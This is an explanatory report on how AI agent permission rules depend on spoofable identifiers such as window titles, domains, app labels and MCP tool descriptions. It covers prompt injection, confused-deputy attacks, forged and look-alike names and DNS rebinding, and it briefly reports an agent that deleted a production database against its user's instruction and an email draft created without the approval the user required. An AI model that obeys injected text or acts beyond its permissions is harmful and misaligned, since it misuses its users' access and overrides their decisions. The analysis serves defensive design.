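# Spoofable identifiers in AI agent permission policies: window titles, domain names, app labels and tool descriptions

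## How AI agents get permission, and where identifiers come in

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions such as clicking, typing, opening web pages or calling other software. A wrong action can spend money or leak a document, so developers give agents a permission policy, which is a set of rules that decide which actions the agent may take on its own, which need a person's approval and which the software blocks. Many of these rules refer by name to what they cover, such as a website the agent may click on, an application it may type into or a tool it may call. The name in the rule is an identifier. Domain names, app labels, window titles, and the names and descriptions of tools can all serve as identifiers.

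An identifier is spoofable if someone other than the party it seems to name can set its value or appearance. A code signature or web certificate is much harder to fake. It gives a verified identity, meaning one that rests on a check the named party cannot fake alone. A window title involves no such check, since the program that owns the window normally writes the title. A permission rule grants the same access whether it relies on a spoofable identifier or a verified identity.

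### One errand through the loop

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to book a train ticket for Thursday and file the receipt with their expenses. The agent works through the graphical interface, reading screenshots or accessibility data (the descriptions of buttons and text that screen readers use) and sending clicks and keystrokes. It can also call a few tools directly.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the basic pattern as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. The model does not touch the computer itself. In the loop that Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the AI company's manual for developers, sets out, the model returns a request, for instance a left click at a pair of screen coordinates. The developer's application performs the click and sends back the result, usually with a fresh screenshot.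 The model then chooses again, until it has no more requests. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice at step $t$ as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $p$ the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ the record of earlier actions and observations, and $M_t$ the agent's stored memory. Text from web pages enters through that record, alongside everything else. The permission check belongs in the gap between the request and its execution. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to ask before each single action, because the model can bundle a multistep action into one turn.

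The agent begins by searching for the railway. The model selects a link from the results based on the title, snippet and domain shown, so a name has already influenced the task before any rule applies. The model then outputs a request to open the address. The program around the model extracts the domain and checks it against an allowlist, a list of identifiers for which someone has granted access in advance. If the domain is on the list, the program opens the page without asking the user.

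At the payment page, the policy requires approval, so a dialog shows the user an amount and a seller's name, and the user has to judge whether that is the right seller. The agent then switches to a desktop program to rename the receipt file, and a rule about which applications it may control checks the label or window title of the program in front. Finally, the agent files the receipt with the expenses service, which provides its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for servers to offer tools to agents. Each tool has a name, a description and optional hints. The model reads the descriptions to select a tool, and the policy allows the call because the tool's name matches a rule.

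Names settled six questions along the way. Code compared strings (the domain, the app label, the tool name), the model interpreted text and pixels (the search result, the tool description), and a person looked at a dialog. A forgery that would never pass a string comparison may fool a person or a model, and the reverse also happens.

A computer-use agent's click doesn't identify the app or website it acts on. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to write policies at the level of clicks and keystrokes, because a coordinate pair has no meaning that a rule could refer to. The name has to come from another source, such as the browser's current address or the operating system's record of the front window. That name can also go out of date. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that windows change while the agent is working, so after a short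 delay the click can land in a different state from the one the software checked.

### Granting a rule and matching a target

All the rules in the errand have the same form: *if the target's identifier is X, allow actions Y*. Someone grants a rule, and software later matches targets against it, including targets that person has never seen.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines *authorize* as granting access and *authenticate* as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Granting a rule is authorization. Matching a rule should include authentication, but comparing two strings does not authenticate anyone unless something else guarantees who can present the string. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses *grant* for a user's delegation of part of their authority to an agent under stated conditions, and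 *approval* for an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

A user can turn one approval into a standing rule. When Anthropic's coding agent asks to fetch from a web domain, answering "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule to a settings file. From then on, including in later sessions in the same code repository, the program compares the requested domain with the rule instead of asking the user again.

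Either the grant or the matching can fail while the other works correctly. If a user approves a look-alike of the railway's domain, every later comparison will be correct, but the permission will go to the wrong party. If the user approves the right domain but the program reads addresses carelessly, the matching fails.

### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

A developer can write "buy tickets only from the railway's own site" into the model's instructions, or write code that inspects each request before running it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls the first method "Pretty Please" enforcement. It is easy to set up and seems to work for any rule that fits in a sentence, but nothing compels the model to comply. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to make no changes. Christodorescu and colleagues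 argue that a guard that refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time still allows it 1% of the time, and attackers can search for inputs that get through.

Enforcing permissions outside the model removes that weakness. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent that permission rules are enforced by the program, "not by the model", and that instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further by treating the whole agent as untrusted and capable of attempting anything, and it puts the monitor entirely outside the agent. The University of Vermont's guidance on the same coding agent distinguishes permission rules, which run inside the agent's own process, from a sandbox, which the operating system's kernel enforces whatever a command does.

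In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions and classified 12 as having deterministic enforcement. Those 12 include designs in which the user makes each decision, so a "deterministic" system can still rely on a person reading a name in a dialog.

Even hard enforcement can rely on a false name. If a forged window title matches the title in the rule, the code will allow the click every time. Zhou and Zhang point out more generally that checking a rule correctly is not enough when the check relies on an incorrect description of the resource or the action. This is arguably the central difficulty for permissions that depend on identifiers. Moving a rule from the prompt into code changes what applies it but doesn't settle how the code should identify the resource or action.

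### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text or images in material an agent reads that the agent treats as instructions. In the indirect form, an attacker with no access to the agent plants the text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or an email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term *agent hijacking* for cases in which such text leads an agent to take harmful actions its user never intended.

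The name "prompt injection" comes from an analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which input to a database runs as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the analogy is misleading. Developers now routinely make databases keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts what comes next from a sequence of text that contains both. David C therefore thinks the vulnerability may never be fully fixed.

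An agent can be right to follow instructions it finds in a document. A user may ask it to work through a to-do list, and it has to read a tool's description to use the tool. Siu and colleagues therefore count something as indirect prompt injection only when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source *and* the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An instruction to delete a file can be routine or sabotage, depending on who wrote it. Applying this definition requires knowing where an instruction came from, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that current agents have trouble assessing this.

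Agents are also exposed to an older problem, that of the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term to describe an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

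The operating system in effect correctly applied a rule of the familiar form (if the file is in this directory, let the compiler write to it), and nobody forged anything. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because users had good reasons to name files in other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and the list of sensitive files would need revising whenever somebody added another. Hardy thought the fault was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, itself and its user, and had no way to specify which one to use. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A capability both identifies the file and authorizes writing to it, so the system doesn't need to match a separate file name against a rule.

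Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused deputy problem to four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. An agent signed in to someone's mail and bank has privileges that strangers lack, and anyone who can put text on a page it reads can, in effect, send it a request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason and, assuming that some injections will succeed, recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

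### Four ways a name-based rule fails

Let $P$ be the party the user had in mind when granting a rule, $X$ the name in the rule, and $r(t)$ the name that the checker reads off a target $t$. The rule allows access whenever $r(t) = X$, but the user wanted to allow it only when $t$ acts for $P$. Inferring that $t$ acts for $P$ from $r(t) = X$ requires several assumptions, and each can fail on its own.

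1. **The name is forged.** Someone other than $P$ presents $X$, or something that passes for it. A program gives its window the title of the expenses application. A homograph, a name that looks like another but consists of different characters, belongs here too. It rarely fools an exact string comparison, but it can fool the person who grants the rule or the model that picks the link.
2. **The name is genuine but the check reads it wrongly.** The target has its own proper name, and $r$ returns something else or compares the wrong thing. Anthropic's coding agent displays one of its tools as "Stop Task" while its rules recognise only "TaskStop", so a rule written with the visible label matches nothing (the program warns about this at startup for rules that deny or ask). The same documentation cautions that a rule which matches the text of a command misses the same program invoked in a different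 form.
3. **The name is genuine but its owner or content has changed.** The domain passes to a new owner, or a tool's developer alters what the tool does. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. The user's grant covered the old behaviour, and the match still succeeds.
4. **The name is genuine and unchanged but hostile content sits under it.** The railway's real site carries a customer review or an advertisement with instructions for the agent. The domain check passes, and it should pass.

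The boundaries between these failures are not always clear. When a window changes between the screenshot and the click, one could say either that the content behind the name changed or that the checker read the name of a window that was already gone. One attack can also combine several failures, for example when hostile text on a genuine site sends the agent to a forged one.

The division is still useful because the remedies differ. A verified identity addresses forgery, but it does little about a developer who changes a tool and signs the new version properly, and nothing about a hostile review on an authentic page. For hostile content, it is more promising to restrict $Y$, the set of allowed actions. For the task of commenting on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, Christodorescu and colleagues propose letting the agent open that issue and write in its comment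 box, with no other access to the site or to the user's browser session. Injected text could still spoil a comment, but it could trick the agent into far fewer other actions.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A specification defines what a name guarantees when everyone implements it properly. It shows whether an outsider could present somebody else's name, but not whether a given agent checks the specified property at all. Makers' documentation is more helpful on that question because it usually states which name a rule compares, but it describes intended behaviour, which can differ from what the product does. Michael and Roesner found such a difference in mid-2026, when Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking although the user had set that permission to "Needs approval". They also acknowledge that outsiders cannot know exactly how closed products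 handle permissions, and that behaviour may vary between runs.

Studies of people measure how often a person accepts a false name, which matters when people grant permissions or respond to approval dialogs. Their results cannot be applied to models without further testing, because a model may miss a forgery that people catch, or catch one that people miss. Experiments on agents usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Because experimenters control the page or the tool description, they can isolate what changed the result. The rate applies only to the model, set-up and attacks tested. It can also be low because the model happened to decline, even though the permission may still have allowed the action. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, as well as the behaviour that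 testers observe.

Vulnerability reports are the most exact about mechanism. A good one identifies the check, the version and the fix, so it can prove that a failure happened in real software. It does not show how common such failures are, since researchers report what they went looking for and vendors do not publish everything. Tests of products on the market show whether the model, policy and interface together resist an attack, but often do not reveal which part failed. Trials of defences can show how much a stronger form of identity helps against the attacks in the trial. An attacker who knows the defence may do better, and a trial that includes only forged names gives no information about hostile text under a genuine name.

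## What each identifier proves according to its specification

In the train-ticket errand, the agent's permissions depended on a domain, an app's label or window title, and a tool's name. For each of these, one can work out from the specification or platform documentation who writes the name, whether two parties can hold the same one, who (if anyone) verifies it and what information it leaves out. Most of these kinds of name are much older than AI agents. Their designers wanted to label windows for users or route requests to the right machine, so it isn't surprising that some of them are poor evidence of identity.

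### Window titles

On Windows, a program sets a window's title by calling a function with a reference to the window and the new text. Microsoft's reference page, *SetWindowTextW function (winuser.h)*, mentions no requirement that the text be unique or match the program's name. In one of Microsoft's newer toolkits, the title bar shows the app's display name until the developer replaces it with one line of code, according to Microsoft's *Window.Title Property*.

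Similarly, Apple's page *title* describes a Mac window's title as a string that a program can read and set. The string can also be the path of the file open in the window, so whoever named the file has written part of the title, even if the program isn't designed to deceive. Browsers usually copy a web page's title into the title bar, so a website can also write part of the browser's window title.

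Apple's ScreenCaptureKit documentation describes a window's *title* as a string that programs capturing the window can read but not set, and that may be missing. On Windows, the text inside a program may come from another program. Microsoft notes that its function for setting window titles can't change the text of a control, such as a button or text field, in another application, but directs developers to a message that can.

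A matching window title shows that some program displayed that text at the time of the check. This can still help distinguish two windows of the same program, such as an expenses form and an inbox, if something else has identified the program.

### App labels, bundle identifiers and signatures

An app's display name is the label a user sees under its icon or in a menu. Apple's *Glossary* defines it as a string shown in place of an item's actual name, so that users can rename an application without breaking parts of the system that rely on the original. Either the developer or the user can therefore set the label, and Apple's own software isn't supposed to depend on it.

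For software, Apple provides a separate bundle identifier, which developers write in the app's configuration file in a form such as `com.example.expenses`. In *Code Signing Identifiers Explained*, a guide that Apple's developer support published in January 2026, Quinn explains that two apps with the same bundle identifier count as the same app throughout Apple's ecosystem. The identifier looks like a domain name written backwards, but this is only a formatting convention, so a developer can use a company's name in it without controlling that company's domain.

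How far a bundle identifier can be trusted depends on the system. On iOS, Apple's developer website checks the identifier's format at registration, and the phone checks that the identifier in the app's signature matches it. Apple also requires an Apple-issued certificate for all executable code on iOS. On macOS, Quinn warns developers of security products not to assume that a bundle identifier is even text, since malicious code might put arbitrary bytes there. Quinn also warns them not to assume that an identifier starting with `com.apple.` belongs to Apple's code.

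Android's counterpart is the package name. The developer also chooses this name, and it also looks like a reversed domain, but the developer doesn't have to control that domain. A device normally has only one app with a given package name, and Android accepts an update only if its signing certificate matches the installed app's or if the old key was used to authorize the new one. This is good evidence that the update comes from the same developer as the installed app, but much weaker evidence that the app originally came from the developer the user had in mind.

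Code signing supplies the check that the other names lack. The developer keeps a private key and uses it to sign the app, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. Apple's *TN3161*, a technical note on certificates, divides the operating system's job into two steps:

1. Verify the signature, which shows that nothing has changed since the holder of the private key signed the code.
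2. Decide whether to trust the public key in this context.

For the second step the system needs a certificate, in which Apple attests that a given public key belongs to a given developer. Apple signs this certificate through an intermediate certificate, which leads to a root certificate that Apple's operating systems trust by default. The developer's certificate also contains a Team ID, a ten-character code that Apple generates for each developer team. A program can claim any bundle identifier, but to present another team's Team ID it would need a certificate containing that ID and the matching private key.

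According to Apple, a successful verification means that all the expected files are present, there are no extra ones, nobody has modified them, the certificate passes a basic trust check, and the code meets its own stated requirement. This doesn't show that the code is fit for a particular purpose, since a developer with a valid certificate can sign an app that leaks documents.

The "stated requirement" in that list is the designated requirement, which Apple's *Applying Code Requirements* describes as the criteria for deciding whether signed code is the same code the verifier has seen before. This is close to what a standing permission needs, since the software has to recognise an app that the user approved earlier. For third-party Mac apps, the requirement typically combines the Team ID with a code-signing identifier, according to an answer from Apple's developer support in *trusting the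 team_id codesign naming scheme?*. Both parts are needed because the Team ID alone would cover everything the team publishes, and the code-signing identifier is a string chosen by the signer, so somebody else could copy it.

### OpenAI's change of certificates

appcatalog.cloud's *Codex*, an entry in an unofficial catalogue of Mac software, gives the code requirement for OpenAI's coding app. The identifier must be `com.openai.codex`, the certificate chain must lead to Apple, two marker fields must be present in the certificates, and the Team ID must be `2DC432GLL2`. The requirement does not specify a particular certificate.

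OpenAI replaced its signing certificate twice in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the events behind the first replacement. On March 31, an automated job in the app-signing process downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The job had access to the certificate and other signing material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and the Atlas browser. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate but treated it as compromised anyway. Part of the cause was that the job identified an outside component by a tag, which can be moved to different code, instead of by a hash computed from the exact version of the code.

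In May, a separate attack on the TanStack library reached two employees' devices. These employees had access to code repositories that contained signing certificates, and the attackers took some credentials from those repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI changed certificates again and set June 12 as the date to revoke the old one. It found no malicious software signed with its certificates in either incident.

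OpenAI publishes the values that businesses need to allowlist its Mac apps after a certificate change. The Team ID and the organisation name, "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", have not changed, although OpenAI also tells administrators to update policies that check the organisation name. The certificate's fingerprints are new because a fingerprint is a hash of the certificate. An allowlist that relies on the Team ID may need no change, while one that relies on the fingerprint would reject genuine apps signed with the new certificate until an administrator updates it.

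The Team ID's stability becomes a weakness if a signing key is stolen. A thief with the private key for the old certificate could sign a fake Codex that had the right Team ID and bundle identifier, and so met the whole requirement. A rule tied to the new certificate's fingerprint would reject the fake, but a rule tied to the Team ID would accept it unless another check blocked it. OpenAI relied on two such checks. It worked to block new notarization of anything signed with the old certificate; notarization is a further approval from Apple that macOS checks for by default. Later, revoking the certificate would make macOS block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it.

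Revocation affects authentic software too. *Alleged malware*, a report by the German technology news site heise, describes how macOS warned users that older copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas were malware and moved those copies to the trash, apparently because of the certificate change. Up-to-date copies kept working.

### Domains, origins and web certificates

A domain name sits inside a longer address, and the other parts of the address prove different things or nothing at all. Take `https://guest@tickets.railway.example:8443/times/thursday`. (The ending `.example` exists only for illustrations, so there is no such site.)

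- `https` is the scheme, which tells the browser to use an encrypted connection and check the server's certificate.
- `guest` is user information, in this case a user name for the server. Whoever writes the link can put almost anything here, including text that resembles another site's domain, without affecting which site the browser contacts.
- `tickets.railway.example` is the host, the name that the browser looks up to find the server.
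- `8443` is the port, which selects one service on that host. Without it, a browser assumes 443 for `https`.
- `/times/thursday` is the path. The server receives it and interprets it however it likes.

In a URL, only the host identifies the site. A check that searches the whole URL for an approved domain can match that domain outside the host, a mistake that has caused some published vulnerabilities.

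The most general part of the host is on the right. A public suffix is an ending under which people can register names, such as `com` or `co.uk`. The registrable domain is the public suffix plus the label to its left, such as `railway.example` in the address above, or `railway.co.uk`. No formula can identify where the public suffix starts, so browsers consult a maintained list of suffixes. The list also includes endings like `github.io`, under which a company gives names to its users.

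Registries give each registrable domain to one holder at a time. A railway that holds `railway.example` can create subdomains such as `tickets.railway.example` without asking anybody, and can let another company run one. A rule that covers `railway.example` and all its subdomains therefore also covers any contractor's booking system or forgotten test site under that name. If the railway lets its registration lapse, the next holder gets the name and any permissions tied to it.

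Browsers separate websites by a narrower unit than the registrable domain. For an address $u$, the origin is

$$\mathrm{origin}(u) = (\mathrm{scheme}(u),\ \mathrm{host}(u),\ \mathrm{port}(u))$$

and two addresses share an origin only if all three parts agree. `https://railway.example` and `https://tickets.railway.example` have the same registrable domain but different origins. Changing `https` to `http`, or one port to another, also gives a different origin. Under the same-origin policy, the browser stops scripts from one origin reading or changing content from another, so a script on a news site can't read a bank page in the next tab.

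An origin doesn't include the path or the user information. A page of customer reviews at `railway.example/reviews` has the same origin as the payment page at `railway.example/pay`, and a checker can't use the origin to determine who wrote the text on either. The same-origin policy also restricts only scripts. An agent that reads one tab and types into another is using the user's access to both, and the policy doesn't stop it from carrying text between them.

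A web certificate links a host name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation whose certificates browsers accept, issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by having them place a random value on the website or in the domain's DNS records. When a browser connects, it checks that the certificate names the right host, is within its validity period and traces back to an authority the browser trusts. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key.

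A valid certificate is strong evidence that the browser has reached a server authorised by whoever controls the domain name, but it is no evidence of that party's intentions. The owner of a look-alike domain can get a valid certificate because they do control that domain. Some certificates also name a company, after further checks by the certificate authority, but a rule that compares origins will ignore the company name because it isn't part of the origin.

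#### How names in other alphabets become ASCII

The domain name system in practice accepts only ASCII, the basic set of Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Software therefore converts each label (the piece between dots) that contains other characters into ASCII. It first normalises the label, for example by making it lower case, then encodes it with Punycode and puts `xn--` in front. `Bücher.example` becomes `xn--bcher-kva.example`, and the Russian ending `рф` becomes `xn--p1ai`.

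Punycode first copies the letters that are already ASCII, here `bcher`, and then encodes what is missing and where it goes. The letter ü is character 252 in Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters. Characters outside ASCII start at 128, and there are six places where one could go in a five-letter string. Counting the places from 0, ü goes in place 1, so the encoder computes

$$(252 - 128) \times 6 + 1 = 745$$

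and writes 745 in a compact notation of letters and digits, which gives `kva`. A decoder can reverse this and recover `bücher`, though not the capital B, because the normalisation is irreversible.

A domain name may have one form in storage and another on screen. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a can look identical but have different Unicode code points, so domains that differ only in that letter have different ASCII forms. A homograph therefore rarely gets past a permission check that compares the stored forms exactly, but a person who sees the decoded name can miss it.

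### Tools under the Model Context Protocol

An MCP server writes nearly all the information that identifies its tools. It sends the client (the program around the model) a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and often a display title, icons and hints about its behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the revision of July 28, 2026, calls the name a "unique identifier for the tool". However, the specification only recommends (SHOULD) that names be unique within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

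The specification recommends that clients distinguish between tools that share a name, for example by adding a server identifier as a prefix. It advises against using the server's self-reported name for this, because two servers can report the same one. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that the sender reports its own name and version, that the protocol doesn't verify them, and that implementations should not rely on them for security decisions. This applies to clients too. According to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), each request in the July revision carries the client's identity, but this is also self-reported.

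Stronger evidence of a server's identity has to come from its web address and certificate if it is remote, and might come from a code signature if it runs on the user's own machine. How far a tool's name can be trusted therefore depends on one of the identifiers already described, or on whoever configured the connection.

Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of type definitions for the official Python toolkit, reserves names for programs and titles for people. An approval dialog may therefore show the title while the stored rule compares the name. The specification recommends that names contain only ASCII letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, which would exclude look-alike letters from other alphabets. It lists no such limit for titles or descriptions.

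The hints, which the specification calls annotations, come closest to a permission. In a blog post of March 2026, maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) set out four yes-or-no hints and the values that clients should assume if a server leaves them out:

| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
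| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True |

A client might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked read-only. Under the current specification, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) extends the caution to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", which on an ordinary reading includes the plain-language description that the model uses to choose a tool.

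The maintainers explain that a server can mark a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The cautious defaults protect users when a server supplies no hints, but not when it supplies false ones. When the hints were first discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title. Under the eventual compromise, each client decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, from the official TypeScript toolkit, is closer to Hosmer's position and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

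The maintainers treat the title as a harmless exception because the worst outcome is a bad display name. That seems too relaxed when a person approves a tool by its title, because they are then relying on the bad display name.

A larger gap is that the rule doesn't define what makes a server trusted. According to the maintainers, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. But the specification allows a server's list of tools to change after installation. A server that supports change notifications should notify subscribed clients when its list changes. The notification doesn't describe the change, so a client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one to find what changed.

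Under the specification, a server may give the model a handle, such as a shopping basket number, to use in later calls. If the server authenticates its callers, the handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authority every time it receives the handle. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy relied on the same distinction between names and capabilities.

The table compares the identifiers. "Nobody" in the fourth column means that the specification or platform provides no check, although an app store or an individual client may add one.

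| Identifier | Who writes it | Is it unique? | Who verifies it? | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window title | The running program, sometimes with text from a file name or web page | No | Nobody | Which program owns the window |
| App display name | The developer; the user may change it | No | Nobody | Who made the app |
| Bundle identifier on macOS | The developer | By convention | Nobody checks control of the domain it resembles | Who made the app, even if it starts with `com.apple.` |
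| Android package name | The developer | Normally one app per device | Android compares an update's signing certificate with the installed app's | Whether the first app installed was the intended one |
| Team ID with code-signing identifier | Apple generates the Team ID; the signer picks the identifier | The Team ID is; the identifier alone may not be | The operating system, through the signature and Apple's certificate | Whether someone has stolen the key, and whether the code is harmless |
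| Domain or origin | The domain's holder, who also creates subdomains | One holder at a time | The browser, through the web certificate when the scheme is `https` | Who wrote the page, and whether the domain has changed hands |
| Web certificate | A certificate authority, on application | No, one domain can have several | The browser | Whether the holder of the name is honest |
| MCP server's own name | The server | No | Nobody | Who runs the server |
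| MCP tool name | The server | Recommended within one server | Nobody | Which server offers the tool, and what the tool does |
| MCP title, description and hints | The server | No | Nobody | Whether they are true |

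## What current agents tie their permissions to

Agent developers don't all tie permissions to the same identifiers, and several don't disclose which ones they use. Their help pages usually describe permissions in everyday terms like "site" or "app". A site could mean a host, an origin or a whole registrable domain, and an app could mean a display name or a signed program, so readers can't tell how easily someone else could obtain the same permission.

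The table shows what each permission covers in five products and which identifier the maker names in its documentation. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and OpenWork's pages have no calendar dates. Google's account of Gemini in Chrome is from December 2025.

| Product | What the permission covers | Identifier the maker names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, user's approvals | A site | None |
| Claude in Chrome, organisation's lists | Sites | None, beyond a mention of URLs |
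| Claude computer use | An app, for one session | None |
| Codex, user's website approvals | A website | Host |
| Codex, administrator's website rules | A website | Origin |
| Codex, user's app approvals | An app | None |
| Codex, administrator's app rules | An app | On macOS, the bundle identifier; on Windows, an app ID or a verified publisher and product |
| OpenWork | One window of an app | None |
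| Gemini in Chrome | Websites that the browser considers relevant to the task | Origin |

### Approving a website

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read pages, click and navigate. In manual mode, Claude first writes a plan listing the websites it will use, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works on those sites and asks again before using any other. In automatic mode, Claude checks each action for safety and asks the user only when needed. "Skip all approvals" mode turns off both the approval requests and the safety checks.

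On some sites, Claude needs approval for every action, and the user can allow the action once, decline it, or select "Always allow actions on this site". Even then, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting authorizations. Anthropic prohibits some actions on every site, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions. In the train-ticket errand, Claude could find the train, but the user would have to buy the ticket.

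These limits reduce the damage if the user approves the wrong site. A standing approval for a look-alike of the railway's site would let Claude click and do ordinary typing there but not buy anything, provided that it recognises the purchase as one. Anthropic doesn't explain how the extension recognises purchases. The guide describes the "Skip all approvals" mode as never pausing to ask, but elsewhere lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode.

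The guide doesn't define "site". Anthropic's *Desktop application* is slightly more specific about a related product, the browser pane in Claude's desktop app, where each site needs its own approval, "including subdomains". Approving `railway.example` there shouldn't cover `tickets.railway.example`, so the unit is narrower than the registrable domain. But Anthropic doesn't mention the scheme or port, so the pane could compare either hosts or origins. The pane uses the same safety model as the extension, but the extension may match names differently.

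The pane also checks a new site's domain against an allowlist before Claude navigates there, except in the two most autonomous modes. Classifiers review Claude's clicks and typing on external pages in every mode, including those two.

Organisations can further restrict Claude with an allowlist of sites it may access and a blocklist that applies regardless of other settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. The lists determine which URLs Claude can navigate to and act on, including in the browser built into the desktop app. If a person types a blocked address into that browser, the page loads but Claude's tools are disabled. Anthropic doesn't specify the format of an entry or how the software matches it, so an administrator who allows `railway.example` can't tell from this document whether they have also allowed a contractor's booking system on a subdomain.

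Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also use websites and desktop apps. By default, it asks before interacting with each new website, which it identifies by host, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. The user can allow the website for the current chat, always allow the host, or decline. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* also describes approval by host.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes site rules that administrators set for an origin, such as `https://example.com`, or for a pattern that covers several hosts. Each rule can set separate permissions for access, uploads, downloads and debugging. If several rules match, Block takes precedence over Allow.

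OpenAI doesn't state whether Codex checks anything besides the host when it applies a user's saved approval. A host doesn't include the scheme or port, so if Codex compares only hosts, approving `railway.example` once covers its encrypted pages, any unencrypted ones and whatever runs on its other ports. No web certificate verifies the name on an unencrypted page. In a managed workspace, a member's approval can't override an administrator's narrower rule. An administrator's Allow rule doesn't approve anything on the member's behalf either, so an action normally needs both the rule and the member's approval.

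OpenAI's most exact matching rules cover the network traffic of commands that Codex runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that an exact host matches only itself, `*.example.com` matches subdomains but not `example.com`, and `**.example.com` matches both. Codex also looks up the address behind an allowlisted name and blocks the connection if that address is on a private network.

This check guards against DNS rebinding, in which whoever controls a domain changes the address it points to, so that a permitted name leads somewhere the user never meant to expose. OpenAI describes the check as best-effort. To prevent rebinding completely, Codex would have to ensure that the connection uses the same address it looked up, which it doesn't do.

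### Origins chosen for each task

With Claude and Codex, a person usually approves the site. In Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, software makes most of these grants. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to origins relevant to the current task. The design keeps two sets for each session:

- $R$, the read-only origins, whose content the model may see
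- $W$, the read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type

The agent can read from any origin in $R \cup W$, but it can act only on origins in $W$, and only those origins can receive what it has read. For the train ticket, a timetable site might be in $R$ and the railway's own site in $W$. An unrelated bank would be in neither, even if the user is signed in there.

The browser enforces part of this by withholding content from the model. An advertisement often loads from a different origin in an iframe, a frame that embeds one web page in another. If that origin is outside the permitted sets, the model never sees the advertisement or any instructions hidden in it. But the model still sees a customer review served from the railway's own origin.

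The planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and selects the next action, can propose a new origin but can't add it. A gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides whether the origin is relevant. Chrome runs a similar check if a page navigates to a new origin by itself. It also limits model-generated addresses to known, public URLs, because an invented address could contain private data. Parker notes that the first version tracks only the read-writable set because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks.

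Origins can be compared exactly, but deciding which ones belong in the set requires judging their relevance. Parker doesn't explain how the gating function would distinguish the railway's domain from a look-alike.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner chooses. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content, and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and can try another plan, or return control to the user after repeated failures.

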